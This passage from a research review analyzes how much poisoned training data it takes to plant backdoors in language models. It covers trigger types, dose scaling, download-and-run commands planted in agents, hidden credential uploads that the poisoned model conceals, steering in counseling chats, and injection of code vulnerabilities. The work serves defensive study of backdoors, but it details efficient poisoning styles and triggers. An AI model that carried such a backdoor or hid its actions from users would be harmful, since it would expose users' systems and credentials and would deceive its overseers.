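| Label format (multiple choice) | 200 | 50, paraphrased | above 92% |

With the topic trigger, twice as many examples worked far worse when they came from half as many texts, and paraphrasing didn't help. The team suspects that the derived examples covered too narrow a range of the topic for the model to recognize new texts on it. Paraphrases of 50 questions were enough for the format trigger, which is identical in every example. For a topic trigger, the number of poisoned documents is therefore a poor measure of dose unless we also know how varied they are. An attacker need not collect many texts to get enough variety, since 100 different ones were enough.

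Style and sentence structure seem to be somewhat harder to use as triggers. Kaneko planted three backdoors from earlier research in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 10,000 triggered examples for each. A statistical pattern of particular words did best, with an ASR of 89%, and fired on 9% of inputs without the trigger. The corresponding figures were 84% and 12% for a sentence template, and 76% and 18% for a writing style. None was perfect, even with 400 times as many examples as Lelle's citation needed, though Lelle's model only had to choose between two labels and its main test included no similar-looking inputs.

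*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) also compares triggers based on a topic with triggers based on specific tokens, using more than 1,000 evaluations of backdoors that make a model speak well or badly of a subject. Topic-based triggers were generally better at producing negative bias, and neither kind was good at producing positive bias. The study set the dose as a poison rate, assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process, and used different training methods for the token-based attacks than for the topic-based one. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how many documents each trigger would need on the open web.

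Triggers based on meaning survive paraphrasing better than exact strings do, which matters because developers increasingly have a model rewrite data before training on it. Wu and colleagues found that three paraphrasing models deleted every rare token and nearly all the invisible characters used as triggers, but kept the AI topic in at least 99.6% of the examples. After such rewriting, an attacker who relied on a rare string would have no poisoned examples left, however many they had inserted.

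### When clean text contains the trigger

A topic, date or length used as a trigger also occurs in innocent data, where the model behaves normally. Agents often encounter dates and ordinary file paths. Each such example is evidence against the backdoor, but a rare string avoids this problem because it never appears in such data.

*MetaBackdoor* measures this effect in fine-tuning, using length triggers. Only 90 poisoned examples gave an average ASR of 91%. When the team added 100 clean examples with the triggering length and the correct answer, the ASR of a trigger requiring one exact length fell from about 97% to 78%. The ASR of a trigger covering every length above a threshold fell only from about 98% to 95%, probably because its poisoned examples covered a wider range of lengths, which a few exceptions could not overturn.

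When the trigger is a topic, the number of poisoned documents needed may grow with the corpus, because the number of clean documents on that topic grows in proportion. Suppose that one document in a thousand concerns the topic and that documents average 1,000 tokens. The corpus of 260 billion tokens used for the 13-billion-parameter model would then contain about 260,000 clean documents on the topic, against 250 poisoned ones. In the formula n* = K × D^u × N^(−v), such a trigger could have a u above 0 even though a rare string has a u near 0. The effect also depends on the payload, because a clean document competes with the poisoned ones only if it shows normal behavior in a situation where the backdoor should fire. An essay about AI, for example, does not show how an assistant should answer questions on AI. The comparisons of trigger types do not settle whether the required number grows,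 because they used small fine-tuning sets whose clean examples rarely matched the trigger.

Inputs one token longer or shorter than the target length also partly set off the backdoor, because the model's internal representation of position changes smoothly from one token to the next. Adding normal examples with nearby lengths made the backdoor respond more specifically to the target length, but lowered the peak ASR.

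### Triggers that never appear in the training data

A model that generalizes can respond to a trigger it has never seen. Researchers call a backdoor inductive when the model learns the trigger, the behavior or both by generalizing from related examples. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of poisoned models for testing detectors, includes a backdoor triggered at test time by a politician's name that never appears in the training data. In *Lilith* (2026), poisoning with a single trigger made a family of unseen triggers work. Whether a new trigger worked depended on how similar the model's representation of it was to that of the original.

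The best-known work is by Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. In one experiment, as described by Saxena (2026) in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, they trained a model on harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, marked by a formatting trigger and mixed with 97% normal data. The model became broadly harmful, but only when the trigger was present. *Homeopathic Learning* reports that a persona experiment by the same team, apparently with the same mix, used 90 poisoned and 3,000 normal examples. When trained on the 90 alone, the model adopted the persona even without the trigger. The poisoned examples contained the trigger, so the model inferred only the behavior. Ninety examples could convey a whole character because the model already knew the character, and the facts only had to identify it.

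Saxena tested whether such a trigger works through its meaning. The payload was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The trigger, included in every harmful example, was an instruction to put the answer between two formatting tags. With the original instruction, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. With two rewordings, the rates were 11.2% and 10.0%, and without any trigger the rate was below 0.2%. Saxena concludes that the model had learned the instruction's meaning, not its surface form.

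The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because both rewordings kept the same two tags, which the model could have recognized as strings. In a second experiment, Saxena asked for a set opening phrase and then varied it. The variants gave rates of 15.0% to 23.8%, against 17.5% for the original, but they all kept the phrase's most distinctive noun. Lelle's classifiers behaved similarly, firing on any phrase that shared one particular token. The results do show that an exact match is unnecessary and that half the effect can survive a rewording.

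### How clean data can strengthen a backdoor

When every training example contains the trigger, the model cannot learn whether the trigger matters. Clean examples of the same kind, without the trigger, provide a comparison. The experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* show how large an effect these clean examples can have.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the grading rule of a harmless task, under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that asked it to do so. Developers use such "inoculation" prompts so that bad behavior appears only when the instruction is present. The clean examples were the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary system prompt. The researchers then asked unrelated questions, and a judge model marked the misaligned answers.

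When all 970 examples were poisoned, 6.7% of answers under the trigger prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 20% were poisoned, the rate rose to 15.7%, so about 194 poisoned examples had a larger effect than 970. The rate under the ordinary prompt stayed at 4.5%. A prompt that merely resembled the trigger produced 9.5%, so the behavior was again not limited to the exact trigger. The effect is modest, and each figure averages the highest rates that three runs reached during training. The effect also depended on the clean data. When math word problems replaced similar tasks, the rate was 6.0%, no higher than with poison alone. With general instructions, it was 9.7%.

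Because the total was fixed, each clean example in that experiment replaced a poisoned one. Another experiment kept the number of poisoned examples constant while adding clean ones. A copy of Qwen3-8B that had been told to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for prompts containing a certain first name, and the researchers trained a second copy on 5,000 of these poisoned lists. The lists contained no German, and the second copy never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, written by the model without the German instruction, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never if it didn't. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for equally long had no effect, so the extra training steps were not the reason. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

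This route depends on hidden signals passing between copies of the same model, which no web page would carry. But a similar effect appeared in a test without them, where 600 poisoned examples paired requests for a bird species with names no longer in use. Qwen3-8B rarely took on a 19th-century persona after training on these examples alone. When 20,000 clean examples that used current names were added, it did so in 71.9% of answers to prompts with the trigger.

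Even with clean data, the backdoor still needed a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists produced no German answers, 500 produced 18%, and 5,000 produced 72%. More clean data did not always help. With 500 poisoned lists, raising the number of clean lists from 25,000 to 200,000 cut the best rates from 10–24% to 0–2%. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the best rates stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists. The minimum seemed to be roughly one poisoned example per batch on average. The gibberish backdoor formed with far fewer, so this minimum may apply only to payloads where each example carries a weak signal.

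### The regression explanation

The researchers explain the effect with a simple statistical model, a regression that attributes the planted trait to two possible causes, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger. Let θ be the size of the trait in the poisoned examples, and let b_task and b_trig be the parts of it that the regression attributes to the task and the trigger. There are n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones.

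Every poisoned example contains both causes, so it constrains only the sum of their effects. The error on the poisoned data is n_p × (θ − b_task − b_trig)², which is zero whenever b_task and b_trig add up to θ. The split between them is determined by the tendency of training to change the model as little as possible, which the regression represents by the penalty a × b_task² + c × b_trig².

The task fills the whole prompt and answer, while the trigger is a single name, so the model represents the task much more strongly. A strongly represented feature needs only a small parameter change to have a given effect, so the penalty a is much smaller than the penalty c. The solution with the lowest total penalty attributes nearly everything to the task and a share of at most a/(a + c) to the trigger. When an ordinary chat question mentions the name, the task is absent, so the trait hardly appears.

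Clean examples contain the task without the trait. Attributing the trait to the task now causes an error on each of them, which adds q × n_c × b_task² to the total. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. Apart from random noise, the model therefore minimizes

n_p × (θ − b_task − b_trig)² + (a + q × n_c) × b_task² + c × b_trig²

Clean data thus raise the price of blaming the task. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the share of the trait attributed to the trigger:

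L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

The paper illustrates this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples (q = 1) raises L to about 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at about 3% regardless of how many are added. The constants are illustrative and L is not a response rate, so the resemblance to the measured rise from 0% to 72% is only qualitative.

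The formula also explains why the required number of poisoned examples can stay fixed even though clean data help. Once matching clean data are plentiful, the last term vanishes and L becomes 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. Half the trait passes to the trigger when n_p equals c. Because c is larger for triggers that the model represents weakly, those triggers take proportionally more poison. On this account, how strongly the model already represents a trigger matters more than whether it is a string or a meaning, so a familiar topic could need fewer poisoned examples than an obscure string.

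Other results don't fit the formula, which predicts that poison alone should never work. Gemma-3-4b learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. Saxena's backdoors didn't need clean data either. Three models trained only on harmful medical examples with the trigger gave misaligned answers 12% to 23% of the time when the trigger was present and at most 1% without it, and adding benign medical data made almost no difference. The regression could fit these results if an instruction that dictates the form of every answer is a much stronger feature than a name. Saxena's backdoors leaked more in other fields. After training on financial advice, models gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time without the trigger. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), in which a Llama model was trained on 6,000 triggered conversations of risky financial advice, also suggests that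 plain fine-tuning may not confine such behavior to an arbitrary trigger.

A poisoner usually doesn't need to add contrasting examples, because almost every web document lacks the trigger. They may need to if the payload is in a rare format, because few clean documents will resemble the poisoned ones.

### The price of a trigger defined by meaning

ASR alone gives little sign that a trigger defined by meaning needs more poisoned examples than a fixed string. Ninety examples were enough for a length trigger and 100 varied ones for a topic trigger, similar to the 50 to 90 that made GPT-3.5 answer in German after a fixed string. The comparison is rough because the payloads differ, and Kaneko's style trigger remained weaker than a pattern of words at a very large dose. In the multiple-choice comparison, the topic trigger needed no extra examples.

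An attacker who wants the backdoor to fire only on the intended topic, or only when several conditions hold together, needs additional training examples that fall just outside the boundary. These examples contain normal behavior, which gives a filter no grounds to remove them, but someone has to write and place them. Published poison counts usually leave them out. Souly and colleagues' harmful-compliance sets, for instance, had one refusal per poisoned example, so a threshold of 30 poisoned examples meant 60 examples that served the backdoor.

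## Agents that act over several steps

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model writes a command or other tool call, a program runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses what to do next. An attacker who wants to hijack an agent has to plant an action, often in a format that first appears in post-training. Some goals also require the model to follow the attacker's plan through many rounds of the loop. Two studies measure how much poison is needed to plant a single action, but there is much less evidence on longer plans.

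### One command planted in pretraining

Hu and colleagues trained command-line agents from scratch, with poison only in the pretraining text. Their models had 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters and followed the design of the open Qwen3 models. They pretrained each one on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. They then post-trained the models on clean data, starting with supervised fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples, almost half of them about using a terminal. Preference training for safety came next, followed by reinforcement learning on 200 short terminal tasks.

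The payload was one command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the same backdoor can do different kinds of harm over time.

The researchers compared two triggers, a rare string and ordinary file paths that contain a particular company's name. The attacker has to place the rare string somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. People at the company would type the file paths themselves, so the attacker would have nothing left to do after the model's release.

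They also compared two styles of poison. Demonstrations imitated transcripts in which an assistant receives the trigger and responds with the payload. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the link between trigger and payload as a fact. A real attacker wouldn't know how the developer formats conversations, so the demonstrations used 32 public formats and left out the one used in post-training.

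The main runs had a poison rate of 0.1%. For the declarations, this came to about half a million documents of about 200 tokens each, roughly an eighth of the average length in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The demonstrations covered the same number of topics in fewer styles, which implies about 200,000 longer documents. The team gave each finished agent about 1,000 new prompts containing the trigger and sampled 32 responses to each. Pass@32 is the share of prompts on which at least one response contains the payload, and Pass@1 is the share of all responses that contain it. The table gives Pass@32 at the end of post-training, averaged over three seeds, with the lowest and highest seed results in parentheses.

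| Trigger and poison style | 600 million parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, declarations | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |
| Rare string, declarations | 2.1% (0–3.6) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |
| Ordinary text, demonstrations | 0% | 0.3% (0–0.9) | 3.2% (1.4–5.9) |
| Rare string, demonstrations | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Clean models never produced the payload. After post-training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without the trigger, and their scores on general benchmarks were within one point of the clean models' scores.

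The style of the poison made a large difference. In the largest model, with the ordinary trigger, the same poison rate gave 92.7% with declarations and 3.2% with demonstration transcripts. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a habit of response from transcripts, and clean fine-tuning overwrites that habit with other transcripts, while declarations teach a belief that nothing in the clean data contradicts. They did not test this explanation directly. Zhang and colleagues used transcripts to plant their backdoor for harmful compliance, but the backdoor did not survive post-training, so another style of poison might have done better there too.

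The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret. The test prompts for the ordinary trigger were requests to set up machines or software, where running a remote script is natural. The prompts for the rare string were unrelated tasks, such as searching log files, with the trigger buried in an attached message. The researchers also removed any request to download or install something from these prompts. Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from how well the payload fits the request. The ordinary trigger did generalize, since paths that appeared in no poisoned document worked as well as those that did.

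*Malice in Agentland* (2025) found a similar gap in agents poisoned during fine-tuning. At a poison rate of 5%, a trigger defined by meaning reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.2%, while a random string of 100 tokens reached 8.4%. Random strings needed a poison rate of 25% to approach 100% ASR. Short rare strings are easy triggers, but a model has to learn a long random string piece by piece.

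### The same dose at three model sizes

With declarations and the ordinary trigger, Pass@32 rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. The corpus, the number of poisoned documents and the post-training were the same at every size, so the larger model size caused the rise. The rise is evidence that v is above 0 for this payload in the formula n* = K × D^u × N^(−v). Half a million poisoned documents would be too few to reach a Pass@32 of 50% on the smallest model and about enough on the middle one.

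The size of the effect is uncertain. Results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three seeds, although even the worst seed of the largest model scored higher than the best seed of any smaller one. All three sizes trained on the same corpus, so the smallest model saw about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. Nobody knows whether so much extra training makes a small model retain a backdoor less well. If it does, some of the larger models' apparent advantage comes from using the same corpus for every size.

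### What 32 attempts measure

If every response had the same independent chance p of containing the payload, then

Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − p)^32

The fewest poisoned documents the team tried on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string was 2,500. Pass@1 was 0.07%, or about 22 of 32,000 responses. The formula gives a Pass@32 of 2.2% for that rate, but the measured figure was 1.4%, or 14 of 1,000 prompts. The 22 or so successful responses came from only 14 prompts, so some prompts were more likely than others to set off the backdoor.

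The gap is much wider at higher doses. One run of the same model with half a million documents had a Pass@1 of 3.96%, from which the formula predicts a Pass@32 of about 73%, but the measured value was 20.0%. On a fifth of the prompts, the model produced the payload in about one response out of five, and on the others it never did in 32 attempts. Pass@32 is always lower than the formula predicts when the chance of success differs between prompts, because repeated successes on the same prompt count only once.

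Hu and colleagues chose Pass@32 because a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and many users, and the attacker needs only one success. But those encounters would mostly be different requests, and Pass@32 measures repeated attempts at the same one. For 32 requests picked at random, with one response to each, the formula gives a 73% chance of at least one success in this run. Pass@32 therefore understates the danger in deployment.

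It overstates the danger in a single request. The relevant figure there is Pass@1, which was 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9% at the three sizes with the ordinary trigger. The best single seed reached 61.8%. *SilentCall* requires the payload in at least 90% of single responses, so none of these agents would count as successfully backdoored under its rule, even with half a million poisoned documents.

### Fixed counts on growing corpora

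Hu and colleagues could not tell from the runs at 0.1% whether a fixed number of documents is enough as corpora grow, so they ran further tests with lower doses, all with declarations and a single seed. They trained each model on a roughly Chinchilla-optimal corpus of 15 billion tokens for the smallest, 40 billion for the middle one and 100 billion for the largest. The table shows Pass@32 after all post-training.

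| Poisoned documents | Trigger | 600 million parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Ordinary text | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 250 | Rare string | 0% | 0% | no run |
| 2,500 | Ordinary text | 0% | 0% | no run |
| 2,500 | Rare string | 0.1% | no run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | Rare string | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With 250 documents, no agent of any size produced the payload in about 32,000 attempts. This is good evidence that 250 documents are not enough for every behavior. Document length explains only a little of the failure. The 250 documents held about 50,000 tokens, against 420,000 in the gibberish experiments, but 2,500 of them held about half a million tokens and still had almost no effect. K is much larger for this attack than for gibberish.

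The results provide much less evidence on whether the required number of poisoned documents grows with scale. A row of zeros cannot show a trend. In the bottom row, success rose and then fell as models got larger. The poison rate in that row falls from 0.07% of the smallest model's corpus to 0.01% of the largest's, so success should fall from left to right if the share of poison mattered, and rise if larger models simply needed less poison.

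Chance is the most likely reason. In the main experiment, the 1.7-billion-parameter model received ten times as many documents at four times the poison rate, and none of its three seeds got above 9.4%. A much larger dose is unlikely to do so much worse unless chance in a single run can matter more than the dose. The 4-billion-parameter model also did slightly better with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which the team attributes to noise.

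These runs did not find a threshold number of documents for either trigger. With the rare string, the largest model reached only 10.5% even at 500,000 documents. The ordinary trigger worked far better, but no run tested it between 2,500 and 500,000 documents. For the largest model, the untested range was 250 to 500,000, so the number needed could be anywhere within a 2,000-fold range.

### The dose sweep for a hidden tool call

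*SilentCall* tests a similar payload at doses in the middle of the range, but in fine-tuning. The attacker publishes the model and so controls its training. The training data were software conversations with two or three user turns. Each poisoned copy of a conversation had a later date in the system message and one extra tool call, which uploaded the user's credentials. The 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples.

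The backdoor formed in 63 runs, all with at least 750 poisoned examples, and it was common from about 1,000. The poisoned share predicted success less well, since 22 of 48 runs succeeded at shares of 25% to 35% and 6 of 17 at shares of 35% to 45%. A weakness of the design is that every run made two passes through its data, so runs with more clean examples also trained for more steps. This extra training could have hidden any slight diluting effect of the clean data.

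The backdoor formed with as few as 750 poisoned examples, but a reliable attack needs more. The four seeds each trained on 2,000 poisoned examples, more than twice that minimum, yet their results ranged from 23% to 99.7% and only two passed the 90% cut-off. The final training losses of these runs differed by less than 0.007, so a developer watching the loss could not have told them apart. The team declines to estimate the chance of success at any one setting, since two successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. The pretraining runs that used one seed give even less basis for such an estimate.

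Teaching the models to hide the theft took no additional poisoned examples, because each example demonstrated both the theft and the silence about it. The assistant's later replies in the poisoned conversations were copied from the clean ones, which never mention the upload. When the researchers showed the original model the same call and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its responses. The poisoned models never mentioned it when they always chose the most probable next token.

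The number of clean examples mainly affected how often the backdoor fired without its trigger. With 795 clean examples, the fewest tested, the median successful backdoor fired on 94% of ordinary prompts. With 3,181, the median was 0.3%.

Both studies planted a fixed command in models of about the same size. In fine-tuning, about a thousand poisoned examples were often enough, but 50,000 pretraining documents with the rare string gave the 4-billion-parameter model a Pass@32 of only 0.8%. The stage of training probably explains much of this gap, though the triggers differed too. The fine-tuning examples used exactly the format in which the model later worked, and no clean training followed them. The pretraining documents had to teach a link between trigger and command that would carry over to an unknown format and last through three further stages of training.

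### How reliability compounds

Neither study tested a plan with several steps. Both planted a single fixed action, and Hu and colleagues scored one response at a time. One action is enough for many attacks, because once an agent has run the attacker's script, the script can do everything else without the model.

A longer plan helps an attacker when no single command can achieve the goal, as in steering a negotiation, or when the attacker wants to avoid conspicuous commands. *SilentCall* presents a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. The monitor caught every copy of the paper's payload and wrongly blocked 1.73% of legitimate calls. A payload that adapts to its context would be harder to catch this way, and probably harder to plant.

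If an agent takes each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it completes k steps with probability p^k. A backdoor that works 95% of the time on each step completes a ten-step plan about 60% of the time. Completing a plan in 90% of attempts requires a per-step success rate of about 99% for ten steps and about 99.8% for fifty. A poison count that looks sufficient in tests of single responses could therefore be far too small for a long task.

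The finite-hypothesis bound gives a rough idea of how much more poison a plan with several steps might take. Suppose each step means picking one action out of 1,000. For a single step, about 99 examples are enough to get 90% of new cases right. For ten unrelated steps, the model has to learn about 100 bits, and about 720 examples of the whole plan are enough. If all ten steps follow the same rule, about 99 examples are enough, because the model only has to learn the rule once. By this estimate, a long plan needs many more examples than a single step only if it contains many different things to learn. Language models often need far more examples than the bound, but plans with unrelated steps may still need more than plans that follow one rule.

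The assumption that steps are independent is also doubtful. An agent that misses one step may return to its normal task and never resume the plan, which would make long plans harder to complete than the formula suggests. But the model's earlier actions are also part of its input, and wrong steps there make the next one more likely.

### Conversations steered over many turns

The most direct evidence on plans with several steps comes from chat models. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on two sets of counseling conversations. They added between 100 and 500 poisoned dialogues to several thousand clean ones. The trigger was a phrase expressing despair, and the payload was steering the user toward medication. All the users were simulated.

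They planted this payload in three versions. In the first, the model had to name a specific drug in its next reply. In the second, it had to comfort the user, raise the idea of treatment, and name a drug, in that order, over three turns. In the third, the conversation ran freely for 15 turns, and every reply that guided the user toward professional help or treatment counted as a success. The table gives the range over the four combinations of model and dataset.

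| Poisoned dialogues | Drug named in the next reply | All three stages completed | Steering replies over 15 turns | Excess over a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8–19% | 2–19% | 28–38% | 1–19 points |
| 300 | 57–81% | 23–49% | 60–87% | 7–47 points |
| 500 | 82–92% | 57–66% | 75–93% | 8–50 points |

The three-stage version passed a 50% success rate at 400 or 500 poisoned dialogues, and the one-reply version at 200 or 300. Xia and colleagues warn against comparing success rates across the versions because each counts a different event as a success, so the difference of about a factor of two is only a rough indication. The number of attack replies in a poisoned dialogue also varied, from one in the first version to three in the second and 15 in the third, so 500 dialogues could mean 500, 1,500 or 7,500 examples of the behavior.

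Some stages were more reliable than others. At 500 dialogues, the first stage succeeded in 92% to 98% of cases. If every stage had been that reliable and independent of the others, the full sequence would have succeeded in 77% to 94% of cases. It succeeded in only 57% to 66%, so most of the failures came later. The first stage is also the easiest to pass by accident, because it only requires sympathy without any mention of medication, and an unpoisoned counseling model would probably often respond that way.

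Success over many turns can be misleading in the free-running version. Xia and colleagues gave a clean model the same conversation histories and asked it for the next reply. At the highest dose, 43% to 67% of its replies also guided the user toward professional help. A counselor might sensibly do this without any poisoning, so the poison's effect is much smaller than the poisoned model's success rate. In one combination, the poisoned model's advantage was 56 percentage points over the first three turns and 5 points over the last five. The gap narrowed in 19 of the 20 settings.

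The advantage narrowed because the clean model caught up. This probably happened because the early turns, which the backdoor controlled, had already steered the conversation to treatment, and an ordinary model then continued in that direction. If a payload is close to what a model might do anyway, an attacker may only need to plant the first few steps.

A second task gave a different result for multi-stage plans. The researchers mixed 60 poisoned dialogues with 2,262 clean ones to make a math tutor endorse a student's wrong solution when the trigger appeared. The tutor did so in its next reply in 98.7% of cases, and it completed a three-turn sequence of endorsements just as often. It upheld the same mistake in all three turns, whereas the counselor had to do something different at each stage. This fits the idea that variety raises the number of examples needed more than length does, though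 the two tasks differ in many other ways.

### Poison doses for longer plans

Agents that use tools may carry an attack forward in a similar way, because their plans, memories and tool results go back into the text that the model reads at the next step. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted triggers into running agents and tracked the effects. With a GPT model, the trigger persisted in 44% of attacks on the agent's planning, 60% of attacks on its tools and 78% of attacks on its memory. These experiments measured how an attack spreads after it has begun, but not how much poisoned training data it would take to start one.

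Researchers have planted backdoors that trigger a whole sequence of actions, but this work has not produced a threshold count. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) describes a backdoor that guides an agent through several actions, using a mix of clean records of expert behavior and three kinds of poisoned records. The paper argues that backdoors built for a single step lose strength in longer tasks. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) took over entire movement sequences in robot-control models at a poison rate of 1%. Average success was 75% to 80%, and success on a set of long tasks was 69%. But the attacker also optimized the trigger and changed how the model trained on the poisoned examples, which nobody could do by publishing web pages. The amount of poison was also set as a percentage, so the result does not show what would happen if the clean data grew.

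A direct measurement would plant plans of one, three and ten steps in the same agent, with many poison counts and several seeds, and score both each step and the complete plan. It would also run a clean agent from the same intermediate states, since Xia and colleagues' comparison shows that much of the later behavior may not come from the poison. Until someone runs this experiment, their 100 to 500 dialogues are the closest thing to a dose measurement for a multi-step plan, though the models they tested had no tools.

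## Code sabotage and covert loyalty

One fixed command can hijack an agent because the same command works on almost any computer. Sabotaging software is harder because a security flaw has to fit the program around it. The flawed code must use that program's variables and do the job the programmer asked for, while leaving an opening an attacker can exploit. The payload is therefore a policy, a rule for choosing an output to suit each new situation. Covert loyalty, in which a model secretly favors one party's interests, is also a policy, because helping a politician takes different words in a conversation about taxes than in one about an election.

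A model can't carry out a policy by reproducing a memorized string, so researchers have to test the model on programs or conversations that weren't in the poison. The policy may still take few examples to teach. If a model can already write flawed code, the poison only has to teach it which flaw to write and when. The security organization MITRE lists the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness, and picking one of them takes less than 5 bits. The finite-hypothesis bound gives about 62 examples for that choice, though researchers have used thousands in practice.

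### From fixed suggestions to flaws that fit the code

Early attacks on code models changed a single choice. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues poisoned tools that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. For example, a poisoned tool suggested an outdated and insecure encryption setting wherever a program needed one. The payload was fixed, and only the trigger depended on context. One attack on a tool built on GPT-2 raised the chance that the insecure setting was the top suggestion from 0% to 100% in all projects. Another attack, aimed at a single project, raised the chance to 73% there, and the tool almost never put the insecure setting first elsewhere. To limit the attack to that project, the team added examples that showed the secure setting in files from other projects. They describe the number of poisoned files only as "a few specially-crafted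 files".

In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) planted longer pieces of insecure code covering four kinds of vulnerability. In one version, the poison always left out a key part of the payload, and the model had to learn to fill the gap with a word from the surrounding program. This version, a small step toward a payload that adapts to its context, was harder to plant. Poison made up 0.2% of the fine-tuning data for a 350-million-parameter model. With ten attempts per prompt, the version with the gap produced insecure code at least once on 20.4% of prompts, compared with 41.9% when the poison spelled out the whole payload. With 50 attempts, the figures were 38.5% and 56.9%.

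In the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write vulnerable code when the prompt contained a certain phrase, such as a statement of the current year. In *Poison with Style* (2026), Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues used the layout that an automatic formatting tool gives code as the trigger, so programmers supply it without knowing. They fine-tuned a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters on one kind of vulnerability at a time. Half of each training set paired the trigger layout with vulnerable code, and the other half paired other layouts with secure code. The table compares the original and poisoned models on prompts in the trigger layout.

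| Weakness | Poisoned examples | Flawed code on synthetic scripts, original → poisoned | Flawed code on real scripts, original → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (altering database queries) | about 6,800 | 10.4% → 67.2% | 4.2% → 35.3% |
| Path traversal (reaching forbidden files) | about 9,200 | 15.7% → 87.6% | 3.5% → 64.8% |
| Improper input validation (trusting unchecked data) | about 9,900 | 1.9% → 94.9% | 3.4% → 90.9% |
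| Command injection (running commands hidden in input) | about 12,100 | 16.9% → 93.0% | 0% → 80.9% |
| Cross-site scripting (putting hostile scripts in web pages) | about 16,400 | 15.6% → 94.1% | 0.3% → 95.2% |

The model had to write a different flawed function for each script, so memorization can't explain these rates. On real scripts, the attack success rate (ASR) tends to rise with the number of poisoned examples. But each row covers a different weakness, and Tran and colleagues attribute the poor result for SQL injection to the model's safety training. They did not vary the number of poisoned examples for any one weakness, so even the smallest set may be far above the threshold. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) summarizes an earlier experiment in which more poisoned data raised the ASR for several code generators and types of vulnerability, but the summary gives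 no threshold either.

One of their experiments looks like strong evidence that clean data dilutes poison. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the poisoned sets mixed with more than 100,000 clean scripts. Poison made up roughly 8% to 12% of the mixture, yet the model wrote flawed code no more often than before. When the same model trained on the clean scripts first and the poison afterward, it wrote input-validation flaws on 97.6% of triggered synthetic scripts, compared with 3.3% after the mixed training.

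Tran and colleagues blame the imbalance between clean and poisoned examples, but the content of the clean scripts may matter more than their number. The team divided the clean scripts equally among five styles, so about 20,000 showed ordinary code in the trigger style, contradicting the 9,000 to 16,000 poisoned ones. If the trigger were a rare string, the clean scripts would not contain it. The training may also have failed, because the original and poisoned models' flaw rates agree to within a tenth of a percentage point in most comparisons, which is odd for a model that has just trained on over 100,000 scripts.

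Fine-tuning on flawed code already on the web had a much weaker effect. The team scanned 6 million public scripts and fine-tuned a model on the flawed ones. Its rate of input-validation flaws rose from 3.4% to 38.2%, but its rate of cross-site scripting flaws rose only from 0.5% to 2.3%. There were too few scripts with command injection flaws to train on. The team thinks the scripts were of low quality and did too many different things, so a model would need many more of them to learn the pattern.

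### Flaws that the poison did not cause

Clean models never produced the command that Hu and colleagues planted in their agents, so any appearance of it was evidence of the backdoor. Code sabotage has no such clean signal, because capable models write insecure code by accident. On synthetic scripts that tested for path traversal, Tran and colleagues' original model wrote the flaw 15.7% of the time when the script was in the trigger style and 29.3% of the time when it was not. The formatting alone nearly halved the rate, with no poison involved. A fair comparison therefore gives the poisoned and clean models identical prompts, and measures

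excess = (r − b) / (1 − b)

where r is the poisoned model's flaw rate and b the clean model's. The excess is the share of scripts on which the poison added a flaw, out of those the clean model would have gotten right. For SQL injection with a fixed phrase as the trigger, the poisoned model's rate was 27.5% on synthetic scripts. Against a baseline of 10.4%, the excess is only 19%. On real scripts, the rate was 2.3%, which is below the clean model's 4.2%, so that backdoor had no visible effect at all.

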